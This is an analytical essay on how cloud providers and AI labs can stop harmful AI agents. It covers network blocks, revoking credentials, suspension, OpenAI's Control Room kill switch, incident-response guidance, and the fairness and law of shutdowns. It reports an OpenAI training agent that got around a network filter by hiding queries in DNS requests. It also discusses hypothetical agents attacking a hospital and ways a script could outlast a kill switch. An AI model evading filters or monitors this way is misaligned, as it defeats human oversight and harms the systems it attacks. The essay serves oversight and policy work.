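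The block also has to cover traffic that administrators usually let through. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the company's network filter by hiding questions to an outside chatbot in DNS requests, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. DNS requests are the look-ups that turn a website's name into an address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. Stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*.

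**Revoking credentials** can restrict an agent even after it moves to other machines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a November 2026 report by the US standards agency, NIST, on a workshop with more than 400 participants. They discussed how isolating a single host may fail to contain an agent that can reach many tools and services, and the report lists containment by authorisation as an area that needs work. A compute provider can cancel the keys it issued, such as those for renting more machines, but not the firm's key for the AI model or a password that the agent guessed at the hospital.

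A recent leak shows why that limit matters. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that someone had exposed their keys from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Lebanon24, only the issuing company could revoke a key, and the account holder might not know about the leak. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

Revoking an agent's access can stop other software too, depending on how the customer set up its accounts. If three agents and the payroll program share one key, cancelling it stops all of them. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert therefore recommends giving each agent workload its own identity, so that a cloud's existing controls can withdraw one agent's access. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session,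 an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

**Suspension** freezes the machine and saves its memory and disk so that it can later resume from the same point. The saved memory may also be the best evidence of what happened, though the provider needs separate grounds to look at it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar pause that OpenAI has used for a model that works on long tasks. A monitor reviews the agent's whole course of action for signs that it is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.

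Letting the customer decide works against an agent's mistakes, because the customer wants them corrected, but it would be useless against a customer who ordered a break-in. If an alarm goes off and no one has complained, a compute provider should therefore suspend the agent but let the customer lift the suspension. Once a victim has complained, only the provider should be able to restart the agent.

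**Termination** frees the hardware and rules out an accidental restart, but otherwise adds little to suspension. It can also destroy the customer's work and the records that would show whether the agent was harmful. It makes sense once an investigation is over, or for a disposable sandbox that holds nothing of value and whose logs the provider has saved.

Cutting a data centre's electricity would go a step beyond termination. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do so quickly and lawfully. On-site backup power had also kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. A successful power cut would also shut down the machines of every other customer in the building.

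### Stops that hit more than their target

A provider can restrict one customer or agent without affecting others only if it can tell them apart. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not distinguish them from US users, so it cut off everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Similarly, when one machine runs three agents, a cloud company working from outside it can suspend only the whole machine.

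*AI-IRS*, a framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that an organisation that can't observe why an AI system behaves as it does may not know how far an incident has spread, and may then suspend far more than it needs to. This complicates the argument for collecting little data. A provider that keeps no connection records protects its customers' privacy, but in an emergency it may have to stop a hundred machines to be sure of stopping the one running the harmful agent.

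A broad shutdown does more harm when other services depend on what is stopped. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that workflows built on a widely used model could fail overnight if it suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, while large ones can afford alternatives. The small software firm may depend on its provider in the same way. A suspension could take its only server offline, while a bank would switch to a spare machine.

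Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree before anything goes wrong. It should cover what a team can isolate without breaking its live services, and the consequences of doing nothing. The customer knows these answers much better than the provider does. A provider could ask for them when it rents out the machine, on the same form it uses to collect an emergency number.

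### What a stop leaves half-finished

A provider may stop an agent partway through a task. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two of the invitations. If it stops there, two people will turn up to a meeting that nobody else knows about. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two guests that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. They acknowledge that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks get more complex, and that some might need another agent to carry them out.

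A fallback that runs on the same machine as the agent stops when the provider suspends that machine, so it has to run somewhere else. To keep working when the provider blocks outgoing traffic, it needs another connection or an exemption from the block. If providers published in advance what each measure cuts off, honest customers could build fallbacks that work.

Stopping an agent does not undo everything it has done. Gulf News points out that if an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel it. Someone then has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. In the night case, the agent's wrong guesses may have locked several doctors out of their accounts, and if one guess was right, the agent may have left a session open at the hospital. Stopping the machine fixes neither problem, so the provider should tell the hospital the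 time of the last connection and let its staff check what happened before then.

Sub-agents raise the opposite problem, because they may keep running after the agent that started them is stopped. Shavit and colleagues want the original user to be able to gracefully shut down every sub-agent an agent has started. A compute provider can do this only for sub-agents on its own machines, and only if it knows which agents belong together. If the firm's agent has handed half of its list to a sub-agent at another company, suspending the first machine leaves that half running. It might also stop the only program that would have told the sub-agent to stop.

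### Automatic circuit breakers

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The circuit breaker that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023 would act automatically as soon as a risk indicator passed a set limit.

Their comparison with stock exchanges is only partly useful. An exchange halts trading in response to falling prices, which are themselves the problem. The trigger they suggested, a rush of new jobs from unknown accounts, is only a hint of an attack, because a popular new product or a university course in which 300 students open accounts on the same morning could also cause it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers published on 12 November by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,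 compares AI shutdown systems with those that halt refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions arise. Like an exchange, a refinery can measure a hazard such as high pressure directly, but a cloud company has no such way to measure bad intentions.

A breaker that refuses new jobs and leaves running ones alone avoids much of the damage, because a job that hasn't started has no half-finished work. It would not stop the agent in the night case, which belongs to an existing customer and has been running for hours. An attacker who learns the limit could also open enough accounts to trip the breaker and shut out every new customer.

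Stopping many agents at once can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to replace them. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose chatbots normally fail in 1% of cases and which has just enough staff to handle those. If all the chatbots fail together, lending stops. Their example involves a shared fault in the AI systems, but a breaker that tripped for every chatbot would have the same effect. The breaker should therefore switch off only as many chatbots as the staff can cover for, or reset itself after a few minutes unless somebody confirms the danger.

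### How OpenAI stops its own agents

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause activity that triggers an alert unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. The alerts come from an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and flags anything that looks dangerous. In June, staff traced a sweep of the network to a known test and let the test continue. Under the newer rule, they would at least have had to conclude that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

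The rule suits a company monitoring its own experiments, since a mistaken pause mostly harms the company itself. It would work badly for the imaginary provider with 10,089 alarms in a night. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take over 100 people working eight-hour shifts. With fewer staff, most alarms would reach the 30-minute limit without being reviewed, and the rule would lead to automatic suspensions based on alarms that are right less than 1% of the time.

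OpenAI has also found that an alert can be much faster than the response. When the agent in September used DNS requests to reach the outside chatbot, an alert came within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment, according to Clubic. The company's answer, which it announced in November 2026, is a system called Control Room. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

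1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which links it to an approved safety case, the documented argument that the job is safe to run.
2. The job attaches this number to every request it makes to a model.
3. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the software refuses the request, and the job gets no more output from any model.

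A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. The delay exists because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. In severe cases, the company lets the monitor stop a job without waiting for a human.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room cuts off the model but leaves the job's own program running. That is enough for most agents, because their loop can't continue without the model. But if the agent in the night case had written a short script to work through its list of passwords, the script wouldn't need the model and would keep trying passwords at the hospital until someone stopped the rented machine. The company that serves the model and the company that hosts the tools would each have to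 act.

If Control Room breaks down, OpenAI refuses all requests to its research models until the system is working again, according to Clubic. This prevents an agent or an intruder from escaping control by sabotaging the switch. In a laboratory, a breakdown means losing some research. If a general cloud company copied the design, every fault in its safety system would cause an outage for all its customers, including hospitals. It would do better to keep existing workloads running during a fault and refuse only new ones.

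OpenAI's design is encouraging because it stops one job and leaves the others alone. But the company uses Control Room only for its own training and evaluation, and has separate mechanisms for its public models. Clubic found no independent verification of the system, and according to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often it stops jobs or how many stops followed false alarms. A cloud company would need those figures most before adopting a similar system.

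A shutdown procedure also needs rehearsal. The commentator Goryachev suggests asking any organisation who is allowed to stop an agent outside business hours, and when somebody last tested the whole process. He thinks most organisations that use agents could name a policy but could not say when they last tested it.

### The US guide of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

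The guide advises organisations to shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent gained access to and rebuild the environments it compromised, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Organisations should also keep logs, model files and records of actions that their controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide also calls for shutdown policies to cover cases where monitors fail or are tampered with.

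Pausing similar agents makes sense in a laboratory, where a thousand copies of one model may share the fault that made one of them misbehave. A cloud company would have to decide what counts as similar. If it paused every agent using the same model, one bad run at the software firm could suspend the agents of thousands of unrelated businesses. It would be better to pause the other agents that the firm runs with the same instructions, but only the firm could readily identify them.

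The guide's definition of an incident would also be awkward for a provider. It excludes actions that follow from an attacker's instructions, so it doesn't cover an agent redirected by a hostile web page. BleepingComputer's article, as Lebanon24 summarises it, objects that responders often don't know an agent's intention during an incident, which is certainly true of a provider at 2:25.

The strongest criticism is that the guide does little for victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's chief operating officer counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI labs disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of those incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He also notes that the guide's list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access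 tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, but the criticism is valid because the hospital and the provider of the rented machine would find little in the guide about how to deal with each other.

The guide is more useful on restarting a stopped agent. It says the organisation should first check that its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's run. The software firm could do this because it holds the record of the run. Before lifting the block, the provider could reasonably ask the firm to limit the machine's outgoing traffic.

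Those conditions make sense only if the agent caused the harm. If the hospital's security department calls at 7:30 to confirm that it ordered the test, the block was a mistake, and the provider should lift it immediately, without asking the firm for further proof.

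## Illegitimate shutdowns: grounds, authority and appeal

An *illegitimate shutdown* means stopping an agent without adequate grounds, authority or fair process. A provider can correctly identify a harmful agent and still have no right to stop it, or no right to stop it in that way. A provider that lifts its block at 7:30 was wrong about the attack, but it may have had every right to impose the block.

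| | The provider acts within its rights | The provider acts without right |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent was doing the harm** | The firm's agent is attacking the hospital. The provider blocks its connections there under a published rule and tells the firm why. | The firm's agent is attacking the hospital. The provider deletes everything the firm has stored and ignores its letters. |
| **The agent was not doing the harm** | The hospital's night staff report a test that their own security department ordered. The provider checks its records, blocks the connections and lifts the block at 7:30. | A rival reports an attack that never happened. The provider closes the firm's account without checking its records. |

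Better detection would prevent many of the stops in the bottom row, but it would not help the firm whose files the provider deleted. That firm may have deserved to lose its connection to the hospital, but the same account may also have held its payroll and its customers' websites.

### Five conditions for a legitimate stop

Shavit and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would use shutdowns to police harmless uses of agents. Five conditions would rule out most abuses of that kind:

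1. The customer could have known beforehand that a rule forbids the conduct.
2. The harm is serious enough to justify interrupting someone's work.
3. Whoever decides is entitled to decide.
4. The measure is no harsher than it needs to be.
5. The customer gets notice, reasons and a prompt appeal.

Courts often hold governments to similar standards. Cloud companies might object that they are not governments, but their customers keep accounts, websites and payroll with them. Stopping a customer's machine is therefore more like a landlord changing the locks than a shop turning someone away, which a shop may do without a hearing. Many countries require landlords to give notice even to tenants who are plainly in the wrong.

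### What the contracts allow

The contract between provider and customer governs most shutdowns today, and it usually meets the first condition better than the others. AWS's acceptable use policy has only six prohibitions. One covers violating the security of any network or computer, so customers can easily foresee that guessing a hospital's passwords breaks it. However, AWS can change the policy by posting a new version. Google Cloud's list of revisions shows three changes to its suspension clauses between July 2023 and October 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports another that affects immediate suspension, dated 3 September 2026.

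The contracts are much looser about how serious the harm must be. AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 allows the company to suspend any part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone. It may do the same if the use could expose AWS to liability, or if the customer hasn't paid. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

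Google Cloud's general terms, in a version from before October 2025, appear to let Google suspend a customer immediately for any violation of its use policy, even though they also provide for a 24-hour warning. Under one clause, Google asks the customer to correct a violation and waits 24 hours before suspending anything. But another clause allows immediate suspension if the customer breaches any of a list of restrictions, and that list includes violating the use policy.

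Neither company's suspension clauses require it to choose the mildest measure that would work, but some contracts are stricter. Law Insider's *Emergency Security Issues Sample Clauses* includes a Google clause that limits an emergency suspension to the "minimum extent" and duration necessary. An Oracle clause that Law Insider found in 62 contracts keeps the customer's data available during a suspension. Such terms are evidently workable, at least for customers who can get them.

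Cloud providers' terms on notice and appeal are also uneven. Google Cloud emails the owners of a suspended project with instructions for appealing, and marks the project for deletion only after nine months. AWS's clauses on suspension and termination don't mention an appeal. In a reseller's copy of its cloud agreement, Microsoft promises notice before a suspension "when reasonable".

### How providers use these powers

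Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research company Gartner who once ran an internet provider's abuse department, writes in CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (2021) that providers want revenue and try hard not to terminate customers. How hard they try depends on the kind of contract.

Customers who sign up by clicking "I accept" go through little or no checking, so some providers assume fraud until they see evidence against it. They may suspend these customers automatically, with little explanation. Large customers with negotiated contracts usually get a warning and help fixing the problem, and often face no automatic enforcement. Leong adds in a separate Computer Weekly article that large cloud providers tend to quarantine the part of a customer's system that is causing the problem.

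Leong relies on her own experience and her conversations with customers and providers, because providers rarely publicise these decisions. Her account is five years old, but the current terms are consistent with it, since they let providers be as patient or as abrupt as they like.

The software firm in the night case, with its one small machine, has almost certainly clicked to accept the provider's standard terms. Its business is testing other companies' defences. Leong notes that some providers might not exempt even honest testers from their ban on attacks, and that such a firm may ask for written permission in a negotiated contract. But providers can set a minimum size or spending level for those contracts, and the firm may be too small to qualify.

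Providers can justify being more suspicious of customers they haven't vetted, because vetting gives them evidence about how likely a customer is to be a criminal. Giving small customers a worse appeals process is harder to defend. A firm's chance of being innocent after a review doesn't depend on its monthly bill, and a small firm is less likely to have a spare machine elsewhere.

Customers' complaints suggest that appeals can be slow. Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, reported waiting more than eight days after Google suspended a project for intrusion attempts, although official guidance suggested two business days. In *Subscription disabled without explanation*, a company in Northern Ireland described losing its Microsoft service in 2022 without learning which rule it had broken, though it later resolved the matter. Posts like these can't show how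 common such delays are, because customers with no grievance have no reason to write them. A customer who had broken the rules could also write one.

A fast reversal doesn't necessarily undo the damage. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension was a mistake, part of an automated action against many accounts, and Google warned none of them. TechRadar reports that Railway regained access nine minutes later. But its disks, computers and network needed separate repairs, and it took about eight hours to recover. Even the programs it ran on AWS and its own hardware became unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google's machines.

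This account comes from Railway, the customer, which published it while Google was still conducting its own review. If it is accurate, Google failed the fourth and fifth conditions, even though it corrected its mistake within minutes.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

In January 2021, a US court considered AWS's contract in a dispute with Parler, a social network that ran on AWS and moderated its users' posts as little as possible. AWS said it had complained to Parler repeatedly for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend all services at the end of the next day.

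Parler went offline that night and sued the next morning. It asked the court to make AWS restore the service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January, in the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but the judge pointed out that the next provision let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler hadn't denied that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence". Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired to help Twitter, which had similar posts. The judge found no evidence of a conspiracy, and AWS could not have suspended Twitter's main service because it didn't host it.

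The decision was narrow. The judge ruled before either side had to hand over its evidence, and she found only that Parler was unlikely to win. She did not dismiss its claims or decide whether the suspension would probably destroy the company. Parler hadn't claimed a violation of its right to free speech, which the US Constitution protects against the government but not against private companies.

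AWS has since changed some of the relevant wording. The policy in the case banned "otherwise objectionable" content, a phrase that gives customers almost no warning of what is prohibited. The July 2021 version dropped it. Under the 2026 agreement, having the right to suspend a customer no longer allows AWS to terminate for cause immediately. The problem must be impossible to remedy, or the customer must have left it unremedied for 30 days after the suspension. A customer in Parler's position would now have a better argument against termination, but hardly a better one against suspension.

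The court considered whether the contract allowed the suspension, not whether the suspension was legitimate. AWS has a strong case on the seriousness of the harm and, if its account is right, on warning. Its case is weaker on the opportunity to appeal, because Parler could only turn to a court by then. The court took ten days, which is fast for a court, but Parler was offline throughout.

### Five agents that test the conditions

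**A lawful but disliked agent** might write posts that promote legal betting. Leong notes that use policies often ban lawful activities, so a provider may have a published rule against gambling. Such a rule would meet the first condition but not the second, because nothing terrible will happen if the agent runs until Monday. The provider may drop the customer with 30 days' notice. If it has no such rule, its employees' dislike of the agent isn't a ground for interrupting it.

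**A competitor's agent** creates a conflict of interest for the provider. Suppose the provider sells its own agent for booking travel, and a rival's booking agent on the same cloud overloads an airline's website. The airline's complaint may be valid, but the provider profits if the rival disappears. Employees with no responsibility for the provider's travel product should therefore decide, and they should take the same action as the last time an unrelated customer's agent overloaded a website. Parler's claim that AWS treated Twitter more favorably failed partly because AWS had no comparable customer. A provider that kept records of past decisions could show whether it had a comparable customer.

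A dissident's agent might collect and publish videos of police violence, and an official might phone the provider to ask it to stop the agent. AWS's agreement lets the company terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", but requires a law or a binding order before the company hands over a customer's content. A customer's work should have the same protection as its data. A phone call gives the provider no authority, so the provider should ask for an order that names a law and that the customer can challenge.

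Even a valid order may come from a government that jails its critics. The third condition doesn't resolve this, because local law entitles the official to decide. The provider may have to choose between breaking that law and helping to silence a critic. The most it can easily do is obey the order narrowly and, if the law permits, tell the customer in time to move the work elsewhere.

**A hijacked customer** has done nothing wrong, but AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for activity in their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless AWS's breach caused it. The provider may legitimately stop the intruder's agent, but it should avoid locking out the owner. In *Project Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a Google Cloud customer complained that the suspension prevented it from replacing its stolen keys and deleting what the intruder had added. Once the provider has established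 who the owner is, blocking the affected machine's outgoing traffic while leaving the owner's controls available would better satisfy the fourth condition.

**An agent dispatching ambulances** to a motorway crash might also, because of a fault, flood one hospital's booking system with requests. This would seriously harm the hospital, but stopping the agent would also cause serious harm. The provider should slow the requests to that hospital, phone the ambulance service, and leave the agent running until the service's staff have taken over.

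The contract may still allow the shutdown. Google's pre-October 2025 terms forbid "High Risk Activities", which in cloud contracts usually means uses where a failure could kill someone. If dispatching ambulances counts, Google could suspend the agent immediately for breach while the crash victims were still waiting. That shutdown would be wrong even though the rule was published and the breach was real.

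### Where the conditions conflict

A hearing takes time, and the agent could keep doing harm until it ends. If a provider gave the firm 24 hours to correct the violation, an agent that tried one password a second could make 86,400 guesses before the deadline. AWS's service terms of August 2025 allow a customer two business days to remove prohibited content. That may be fast enough for an illegal file, but it would let an attack that started early on Saturday continue into the next week.

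The provider therefore has to act first and hear the customer afterwards. That is fair only if the stop becomes harder to maintain as time passes:

- For the first hour, a complaint that matches the provider's own records is enough to block the connections.
- To continue, an employee must have tried the emergency number and sent written reasons.
- After a day, someone who took no part in the decision must review it.
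- The provider deletes nothing until the appeal is over.

The block should lapse if the provider misses one of these steps, but not if the customer fails to respond. Otherwise, a criminal could end a block by ignoring the provider's calls. The time limits are debatable, and a small provider may need longer to find a second reviewer.

Clear rules can also help attackers. A provider can publish what conduct it forbids and what measures it may take, but it should keep its alarm thresholds secret so that attackers can't stay just below them. Giving reasons for a shutdown may also reveal who complained. The firm needs the time and destination of the connections to defend itself, which will usually identify the hospital, but the provider can leave out the name of the employee who called.

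The fourth condition can conflict with privacy, since a provider that knows little about a customer's agents may have to stop them all. A customer may reasonably prefer more privacy even if it means a less selective shutdown, but should make that choice before an emergency.

### Reports and reasons under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act protects customers more than most contracts do. Article 16 requires hosting services of every size to let people report illegal content electronically. A complete report explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact electronic location and usually names the person reporting it. The provider must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay or arbitrariness, and tell that person the outcome.

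Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to give a customer a clear statement of reasons if it suspends their service or account because their information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. The host must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. It must cover the facts, any use of automation in the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 9, an authority that orders a provider to act against illegal content must also state its legal basis and reasons, and the provider must tell the customer about the order.

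These duties probably bind a company that rents virtual machines to EU customers, since the Act treats cloud computing as a form of hosting. It is less clear whether they cover a managed model service that stores nothing, or a company that rents out bare metal. It is also unclear how well they fit the night case, because the Act concerns information that a customer provides, and the hospital is complaining about login attempts. A lawyer could argue that the attacking program is stored information, but a provider could argue that it stopped conduct rather than restricting information, and so owes no statement.

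The larger gap is in appeals. The Act's rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement apply to online platforms, which distribute users' information to the public, and exempt most small companies. A cloud company that only supplies infrastructure isn't a platform under these rules, so it may have to tell the firm why it stopped the machine but not have to reconsider the decision.

### Whether the law should make providers act

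AWS's agreement lets the company suspend a harmful customer but doesn't require it to. A provider that ignored the hospital's call would save the cost of an employee's night shift. This incentive is the best argument for a legal duty to act, especially when an agent runs entirely on rented machines and nobody else can stop it.

The argument against a duty is that it would make providers stop too many agents. Under the rule $p>C/(C+L)$, a provider should be more than 33% sure before a termination that would cost an innocent customer 50 ($C$) and save a victim 100 ($L$). A company that cares only about money would use its own losses for $C$ and $L$ instead. If a wrong stop costs the provider 1 in fees, again an invented number, its $C$ would be 1 instead of 50.

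| What the provider pays for | Its cost of a wrong stop | Its cost of letting harm continue | How sure it wants to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's losses | 1 | 0.1, in complaints | 91% |
| The victim's losses | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Both sides' losses | 51 | 100 | 34% |

Without liability, a provider waits until it is nearly certain an agent is harmful before shutting it down. If it has to compensate only the victims of harmful agents, it cuts off almost anyone who attracts suspicion. It comes close to the right threshold only if it also has to compensate customers it wrongly shuts down.

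Current contracts would push it towards the second row. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and caps other damages at the previous 12 months' fees, which is $480 for a customer who pays $40 a month. AWS may also suspend a customer whose use could expose it to liability, so a new legal duty towards victims would automatically widen that power.

A duty to detect every harmful agent would be even worse, because providers would have to search everyone's activity to meet it. Requiring them instead to respond to well-supported complaints would avoid that search and still help the hospital.

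### Safe harbours, review, published counts and compensation

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows certain steps. Under its terms, for example, Google responds to complaints of copyright infringement and, in appropriate circumstances, terminates repeat infringers to keep its protection under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This suggests that companies will build a safe harbour's requirements into their contracts, so those requirements need careful drafting. If protection depends only on obeying complaints, a provider has little reason to question a false one.

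A safe harbour for stopping agents should therefore also require the provider to check the complaint against its own records, choose a narrow measure and offer the customer a review. If the provider did all this, it would owe nothing even if the hospital turned out to have ordered the test. It would lose its protection if it ignored the complaint or deleted the firm's account because of it. Courts would still have to decide what counts as narrow, and small providers might find the steps expensive.

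Independent review would help most when the provider has an interest in the result, as with the competitor's agent. Few outside reviewers could judge a complaint at 2:25, but one could do it the next day from the short record the provider has already made. The reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to read connection records and shouldn't depend on one provider for most of its income. Routine cases hardly justify the expense of a review, so a customer might pay a modest fee that is refunded if it wins.

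Published counts of shutdowns would give researchers better evidence than forum posts, but they would be easy to misread. Suppose a provider stops 1,000 machines in a year, 40 customers appeal, and 30 of them win. The provider could say it reversed only 3% of its decisions, while a critic could say it lost 75% of the appeals. Neither figure shows how many of the 960 shutdowns that nobody appealed were also wrong. A reviewer could estimate that by checking a random sample of them. Separate figures for negotiated and click-through contracts would let researchers test Leong's account of how differently providers treat the two.

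Compensation can cover losses that apologies and statistics do not. Under AWS's agreement, a suspended customer gets no service credits for the lost time, and AWS may keep charging fees. A provider could at least waive fees during a mistaken suspension and pay the customer a fixed sum for each day it lasts. Full compensation would give the provider a stronger reason to be careful, but one wrong suspension of a large online shop could cost more than a small provider earns in a year. Insurance could spread that cost. People who knowingly make false complaints should also pay, if they can be identified.

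### When a business depends on one provider

This matters more when the customer has nowhere else to go. Parler told the court that losing AWS threatened it with "extinction", and claimed that AWS had a third of the global market. That figure came from one side in a lawsuit, and market share alone doesn't show how hard it is to leave. Leong (2021) wrote in SiliconANGLE that moving away from a cloud provider takes at least a year in most cases, while a suspended customer may have only hours.

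InfoQ (2026) concludes from Railway's outage that running copies of a system in several of a provider's data centres protects a company against failures, but doesn't help if the provider suspends the account that controls them all. Railway already used its own hardware and a second cloud, but one remaining dependency on Google was enough to take everything down. A small software firm is unlikely to do better, and maintaining a complete second system could cost more than the firm's machine does.

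The firm could more easily keep a recent copy of its data somewhere else. Providers can help by letting suspended customers download their files, as the Oracle clause allows. AWS promises to keep a customer's content for 30 days after the contract ends, but not if AWS terminates it for cause, when the customer is least likely to have prepared. If the files may contain stolen passwords, the provider has reason to delay the download until someone has checked them, but rarely to destroy them.

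Providers should also offer a more thorough review and appeal process when customers depend on them more. A company that hosts a tenth of a country's businesses can afford to keep reviewers on duty at night, and its customers would find it harder to switch providers after a mistaken shutdown. A host with 50 customers and many rivals could reasonably offer a more limited process.

Cooperation between providers can make a wrongful shutdown worse. Sharing a firm's name would help providers stop an agent that restarts at another company. But if every provider refuses customers on a shared list, one mistaken entry could shut a firm out of the whole market, and an appeal to the provider that made the entry may not reach the others. Providers would do better to share the technical details of the current attack, with an expiry date and without the firm's name.
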